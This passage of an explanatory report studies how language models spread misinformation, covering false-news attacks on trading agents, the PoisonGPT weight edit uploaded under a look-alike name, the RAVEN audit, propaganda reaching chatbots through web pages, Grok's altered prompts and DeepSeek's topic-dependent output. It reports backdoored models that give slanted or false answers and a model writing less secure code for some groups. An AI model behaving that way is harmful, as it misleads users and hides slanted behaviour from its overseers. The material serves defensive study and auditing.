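Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune until the label was removed. The models tested were mostly small and cheap, and Wang and Saxena argue that these are the ones retail traders would use. On five of the strongest attacks, with labels, the larger GPT-4o changed its decision 44% of the time, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, did so 45% of the time. GPT-5 ignored the false reports about executives for the two stocks it had no position in, but often acted on them for the three it already held.

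The arrangement of the agents mattered more than the choice of model. When three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trader, the success rate fell from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, the rate stayed at 74%, because they tended to reach a consensus around the false report.

The financial losses were small, and some false news led to gains. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks, with an account that held $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A single false item left the account $30 to $125 better off on average than it would have been. A campaign of false good news, repeated throughout the period, left it $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, but also exposed it to larger falls along the way. A campaign of false bad news cost $309 on average, about 3% of the starting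 money.

The attacker controlled what the agent did, but whether that made or lost money depended on the market. The simulated orders had no effect on prices, so the replay can't show a crash, even though the paper's title suggests one. Wang and Saxena argue that many agents reading the same feed could trade the same way at once and move the price, but they leave this to be tested in a market simulation.

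### False input and a model that falsifies

Wang and Saxena explicitly exclude poisoned training data. Their agents worked as designed but were given bad information, which is closer to retrieval contamination than to a backdoor. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, makes the same distinction. It classes backdoors as attacks on training, with credit approval and fraud screening as the likely targets, and manipulated inputs as attacks on systems in use.

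A false headline can reach every agent that reads the feed, whichever model the agent runs on, but a second source can expose it. Adding sources wouldn't necessarily stop a backdoored model, which could misreport a correct headline, though it would affect only its own users. The arrangement that cut the success rate to 9% might also fail, because three analysts running on the same backdoored model could all make the same mistake.

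The success rates for false headlines are weak evidence of how well a backdoor would work. A false headline supplies the only account of an event that never happened, while a backdoor would usually have to override a true figure in the agent's input.

### How large the harm could be and how long it could last

A false report can briefly move a market. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that S&P 500 companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The effect depended on a trusted account with a huge audience.

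A chatbot that misstates inflation is unlikely to move market prices. Genuine surprises in inflation data do move them, by about 2.1% for the S&P 500 according to research Wang and Saxena draw on, but everyone trading on that news sees the official figure at about the same time. A fund that got a different number from its assistant would be trading against people who had the right one, so it would lose money and have a strong reason to find out why. Less closely watched information, such as a small company's finances, gets fewer such checks.

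Shifts in belief are slower to correct, but they do fade. A month after Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. The published comparison implies that a single message from GPT-4o moved people by about seven points out of 100. If the same share of that effect lasted a month, between 2.6 and 3.0 points would remain. If a backdoored model gave the slanted answer only 44.5% of the time, as happened for Biden in the attack on Alpaca, a rough estimate of the average shift among everyone who asked would be a little over one point. GPT-4o's messages were written to persuade, so a subtly slanted answer could well have less effect.

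Corrections can also work. After the model with its safeguards removed had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and had it rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19 points and ended up almost six points lower than before the experiment. But in the autocomplete study, telling people afterwards that the assistant had been biased changed nothing. The conspiracy correction may have worked because it rebutted specific claims, and a slanted answer may contain no false claim to rebut. Users of a backdoored model would also get no correction until somebody discovered the backdoor, and even then the developer would have to work out which of them had seen a false answer.

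The main reason to expect more harm is repetition. All of these experiments measured one or two sessions, while a backdoored assistant could give the same slant every time someone asked about the subject, for months. It is unknown whether such effects add up, though research on older media suggests they can. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. But those viewers probably watched many hours of a channel devoted to politics, while most users would ask a chatbot about a given politician only occasionally. Users would also see other news, which none of the experiments allowed for.

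A one-point shift that disappears within weeks would make little difference to most people's views of a company or a law, but it could decide a very close election if people asked the model their questions in the last few days before voting.

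## What has been observed in released and deployed systems

Chatbots have repeated propaganda many times. In the best-documented cases reported by early October 2026, the evidence points to web pages the chatbot had looked up, instructions someone had added to its prompt, or a policy its developer followed openly. None of these cases shows that anyone secretly planted a misinformation backdoor in a widely used model. In 2023, two researchers did plant a falsehood in a model that anyone could download, and then announced it themselves.

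### PoisonGPT, a staged demonstration

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They worked for Mithril Security, which was about to launch an open-source tool for proving where a model came from.

They used an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Like *MEGen*, it treats a layer of the model as a lookup table and changes what the layer returns for one subject, here the first man to land on the moon. The change is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row, which is the smallest form the two tables in a set of add-on weights can take. The trigger is a topic, so any user who asks who first walked on the moon could receive the false answer.

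Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under the real name, so the trick relied on users misreading or mistyping the name. Their hypothetical victim was a school that wanted a chatbot to teach history.

The altered model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin take this as evidence that benchmarks can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic statements about groups of people, so it could not have caught an error about the moon. A history test that included a question about the moon landing might have caught it. The small difference in accuracy does suggest that the edit did little damage elsewhere.

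The demonstration consists of one false answer and one correct answer, with no attack success rate or false activation rate. It also does not show whether the model would have kept naming Gagarin in a longer conversation. When Slocum and colleagues tested a different editing method in 2025, the edited models mostly failed to apply the false fact to indirect questions.

Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers announced what they had done. In a press report kept by the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but hadn't mentioned that it would upload the model. He called PoisonGPT "mostly an educational example with little impact", because GPT-J was not very powerful. It showed that someone could upload such a model to a public platform, but it didn't show that anyone relied on the model.

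Other people have uploaded models intended to do harm, but with a different kind of payload. Synacktiv, a security firm, describes models on Hugging Face whose files contained hidden code that ran when someone loaded them and gave an outsider access to the computer. Security reports also call this a backdoor, but it attacks the user's machine and doesn't affect what the model writes.

### An audit for unusually uniform answers

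Anyone who had both versions of GPT-J could find the edit by comparing their weights. Most released models have no clean version to compare with, so an auditor has to use other developers' models instead. Min, Pham and colleagues, who also designed CROW, built such an audit, called RAVEN, in *Propaganda AI* (2025). It looks for questions that one model always answers in the same way while most other models answer differently.

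The researchers chose twelve sensitive topics, including vaccination, immigration policy and Tesla, and three perspectives on each. With ten questions for every combination, they had 360 questions, and they put each one to each model six times. GPT-4o-mini then grouped the six answers by meaning, placing two answers in the same group if each implied the other. RAVEN measures how spread out the answers are with a quantity called semantic entropy:

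SE = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy is 0 if all six answers mean the same thing, and about 0.45, using natural logarithms, if five agree and one differs. The cut-off was 0.3, so only unanimous answers would pass on that scale. Every case the researchers list has an entropy of 0.

The audit then compares the model's main answer with those of the other four models and calculates a suspicion score:

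S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when the entropy is 0. Divergence also runs from 0 to 100, and rises with the number of other models that disagree and how much their answers differ. RAVEN reports a case if the score is at least 85 and at least 60% of the other models (three out of four) disagree. A model whose answers all agree therefore needs a divergence of at least 75 to be reported.

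The table shows the cases that reached this score.

| Model | Cases scoring 85 or more | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4 | uniformly positive about Tesla's handling of Autopilot safety |
| GPT-4o | 4 | a cautious climate policy would undermine scientific warnings |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | rejected security arguments for surveillance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | consistently negative about one public figure |
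| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | none |

Min and colleagues report unusual behaviour on nine of the twelve topics, but in only twelve of 1,800 pairings of a model with a question, or less than 1%. The DeepSeek model's clean result is weak evidence about the company's main models, because the model tested is a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of a larger one. The test also included no topics specific to Chinese politics.

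The researchers tested whether RAVEN could catch a planted slant by fine-tuning four of the models on 100 hostile answers about a public figure they call Entity-X and 100 ordinary answers about other subjects. After fine-tuning, Mistral's answers averaged about 2.0 for Entity-X and 3.8 for other subjects on a five-point scale of tone. The DeepSeek model was least affected, averaging 2.4 and 3.4. RAVEN flagged between 71% and 100% of the questions about Entity-X, depending on the model. This test was easier than a real audit because Entity-X was already on the list of topics.

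The one case listed for the unaltered Llama 3.1 was also about Entity-X. RAVEN therefore gave high scores for hostility towards this person to both a model the researchers had attacked and one they hadn't. An auditor who saw only the two flags couldn't tell which model contained the planted slant.

Min and colleagues describe a RAVEN flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. Developers train on different data and teach their models to handle disputed subjects differently. A model may also drift towards what its training text treats as the ideal example of a concept, which produces uniform answers without any attack. And because RAVEN doesn't check whether an answer is true, it would flag the only correct model if the other four shared a mistake.

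The flagging rule also differs from the behaviour that the researchers set out to find. They define the effect of a topic as

Δ = P(answer of type A, with the topic) − P(answer of type A, without the topic)

A backdoor should make the behaviour much more likely when the topic is present than when it is absent. But RAVEN compares one model with other models, not the same model with and without the topic, so a high score doesn't establish that the topic caused the behaviour.

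RAVEN could also miss a backdoor that works only part of the time, because its rule requires all six answers to a question to agree. The backdoored Alpaca gave negative answers about Joe Biden 44.5% of the time. If every answer independently had that chance of being negative, all six would be negative less than 1% of the time. The chance would be higher if some questions nearly always produced a negative answer.

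### Propaganda from web pages

A model can also repeat propaganda because it found the claims online. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine studied how chatbots handle claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The organisation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it.

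The researchers wrote questions in English, French and German about 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, and collected 3,000 answers from models made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. About 500 answers (16.6%) served the propaganda's purpose by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the user about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way. Adding the first two figures would overstate how often the models spread the claims, because an answer can omit the warning without spreading the claim.

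*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that Ukraine was processing human bodies into meat products, and that Mistral Small 3.2 supported a claim about President Zelenskyy's cryptocurrency mining. OpenAI replied that it had retired the model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model from its finished product, so the 16.6% figure may not apply to what ordinary users see.

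Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, attributes the results to retrieval contamination and says the method works "without touching the model at all". The answers cited the operation's content through 437 different links across a group of sites that made one source look like many. This is a political use of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of getting web content into chatbots' answers.

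flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post about the study, objects that the test can't distinguish pages the models had just looked up from pages they remembered from training. This is a fair criticism. A cited link suggests a search, but a model can also reproduce a web address from memory. The post also disputes the evidence that the operation deliberately prepared its pages for AI systems. Miller says that 98% of the audited pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text, but according to flyingpenguin a standard plugin for the WordPress publishing system adds that setting by itself, and it appears on Demos's own website too.

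Neither explanation requires a backdoor. Models from five competing companies all cited the foundation favourably, and it is much more likely that they drew on the same web pages than that someone planted the same hidden behaviour in all five.

Other tests have produced very different rates:

- flyingpenguin cites a study by researchers in Manchester and Bern in which chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 5% of answers, whereas the company NewsGuard had reported 33%. They attributed the problem mainly to subjects with little reliable coverage.
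- Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found that almost a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources.
- Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of 128 answers each.

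The last test deliberately chose subjects that mainstream outlets hardly cover, and citing a source is not the same as repeating its claims. The three figures therefore can't show whether the problem is growing, though they suggest that results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Lawfare argues that state outlets often publish such material mainly to infect AI models. That would make the contamination deliberate, but the false claims would still come from the pages rather than from a trigger.

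The language of a question can also look like a trigger. Samokhodskyi's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* put seven questions about disputed claims, such as who provoked the war in Ukraine, to six chatbots in different languages and found systematic differences in their answers. An attacker could build a backdoor that activates in a chosen language, but a model can also learn or retrieve different accounts from each language's newspapers and websites without anyone having tampered with it.

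### A contract to shape chatbot answers

A filing with the US Justice Department shows a government paying for this kind of influence. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who try to influence American opinion for a foreign government to disclose the work. Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager, registered his firm Clock Tower X on 18 September 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). The State of Israel hired the firm through the advertising group Havas for $6 million. Later reports, including Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza*, put the contract at $46.5 million.

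The contract called for websites and content that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to Responsible Statecraft. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports that, under the contract, the client would judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reached. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using websites to influence chatbots, and defended the work as transparent.

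The aim is the same as in sentiment steering, but the method doesn't change the model. Drop Site asked the AI search service Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the US. It answered "Yes", and its top source was one of Parscale's sites. Microsoft Copilot also cited his sites. This fits retrieval contamination, since the service listed the page as a source, but Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without it. A better test would repeat the question many times with the site blocked, and ask the same question about other allies.

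The filing proves that someone intended to change chatbots' answers, which RAVEN can't establish. But the filing doesn't show that any answers changed, and the contract did not give Clock Tower X access to a model's training or weights.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, twice blamed strange political behaviour in 2025 on changes to the system prompt. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI. A senior engineer said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

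On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X, including those who had asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

Both cases show that one person with access can alter what a popular chatbot tells the public, but the changes were to the prompt, not the weights. In February, users could read the instruction itself. The evidence of a prompt change in May is weaker because outsiders had to rely mainly on xAI's explanation, although the sudden start of the behaviour fits an edited prompt better than a newly trained model. At best, the May change resembled a backdoor with a very high false activation rate, because the payload appeared in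 so many unrelated conversations that users noticed it within hours.

### Topic-dependent answers from DeepSeek

The case that most resembles a topic trigger involves models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It reported that they repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison.

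Two months later, the security company CrowdStrike reported that political subjects also affected the quality of DeepSeek-R1's code. The model wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no sensitive terms. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model, so neither a web search nor a filter in DeepSeek's app could explain the difference.

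Political answers that follow the Chinese Communist Party line nearly meet the definition of a backdoor. If the developer trained the model to give them, someone chose the subjects and the response, and the behaviour is in the weights. The main difference is that the policy is public. Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, so a user can learn in advance that answers about Tiananmen Square will be slanted or missing. Knowing this doesn't make the answers more accurate, and someone who uses the model through another company's product may not know whose model it is.

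The insecure code is different because nobody has shown that anyone intended it. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for particular groups, and suggested instead that political training had taught the model to associate certain names with negative qualities, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. The model also produced flawed software rather than a false statement, so this wouldn't be misinformation even if it were deliberate.

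A government that controls a chatbot's developer can decide how the chatbot is trained. Russia can't do this with a popular chatbot because, as Riddle, an online journal about Russia, points out, it has no globally competitive model of its own. It has to get its text into the material that other countries' models use.

### Telling the causes apart

If a popular assistant gives Norland's unemployment rate as 6% when the official figure is 9%, an investigator can tell the possible causes apart by changing one part of the system at a time. The table shows what the investigator would usually find after each change.

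| Check | Backdoor | Retrieval contamination | Hidden instructions | Open policy trained into the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same weights without search or a system prompt | error remains | error disappears | error disappears | error remains |
| Keep the service as it is but block the doctored page | error remains | error disappears | error remains | error remains |
| Ask about similar countries | only chosen subjects are wrong | subjects with bad pages are wrong | subjects named in the instructions are wrong | subjects covered by the policy are wrong |
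| Examine the records | poisoned examples or an unexplained edit | the page in the search log | the instruction in the prompt log | a published rule or training guide |

Running the weights offline is the most informative of these checks. If the live service outputs 6% in 90 out of 100 conversations and the offline model outputs 9% in 95 out of 100, the cause is almost certainly outside the weights, provided both use the same weights. They may not, since a company can release one version and run another. A cryptographic fingerprint of the files would show whether the two versions match, if the company let someone check them on its servers.

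The offline test can also miss a backdoor. The trigger could be a phrase in the operator's system prompt or on a web page, so removing the prompt or the search results would also remove the trigger. An investigator who gets a correct answer offline should therefore restore the original prompt and pages one at a time. If a harmless-looking phrase brings back the false 6%, and nothing in the text mentions that figure, the investigator should again suspect the weights.

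If a model still makes the error with search switched off, matched questions can help to rule out hallucination and a general slant, but they can't show whether someone planted the error. A model that absorbed a few hundred false web pages about Norland during training might behave exactly like one that an attacker had poisoned. Running Demos's questions with search switched off could answer flyingpenguin's objection about memory, but a claim learned in training still wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

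Training records can help investigators trace the false figure to its source. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an investigator could find the first copy that gives the false figure and look at the data added just before it was saved. A batch of 500 near-identical false answers from one contractor would be strong evidence of poisoning, and messages discussing the plan would be stronger evidence. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell who wanted the model to behave this way, even if they can study its behavior using a complete copy of the weights.

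Few downloadable models come with records that link them to their training data and code. Huynh and Hardouin point out that publishing the data and code isn't enough, because random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights. They proposed a tool, which their company was building, that would give a model a cryptographic certificate linking it to its data and training code. The certificate would have exposed a swapped model like PoisonGPT, but it wouldn't help if the certified data was already poisoned.

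### How much the lack of confirmed cases matters

A lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that no backdoors exist when investigators are less likely to find and confirm them. Suppose ten widely used models had misinformation backdoors, and each had an independent 2% chance of public confirmation. The chance of no confirmed cases would be 0.98^10, or about 82%, compared with 100% if no such backdoors existed. Someone who initially gave a 50% probability to ten models having backdoors and 50% to none having them should therefore still give the first possibility about 45%.

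If each backdoor had a 50% chance of confirmation instead, the chance that all ten stayed hidden would be only about one in 1,000, and the absence of confirmed cases would be strong evidence that they didn't exist. The true chance of confirmation is unknown, but there are reasons to think it is low. Investigators have to suspect the right subject, the weights of many popular models are secret, and false answers have several causes more common than a backdoor. Confirmation also requires training records or help from an insider, and outsiders rarely have either.

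None of this shows that hidden backdoors are common. There may be no confirmed cases because there are no backdoors to find, and propagandists have easier options. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes tools for influencing chatbots' answers that are sold openly on Chinese shopping sites, at about $520 to $4,765 for three months. Planted web pages can reach several companies' chatbots at once, and planting them doesn't require access to training data. They are also much easier to detect, because investigators can find the public websites, the cited links and sometimes a signed contract. Investigators would find more cases of web manipulation than of backdoors even if the two were equally common.
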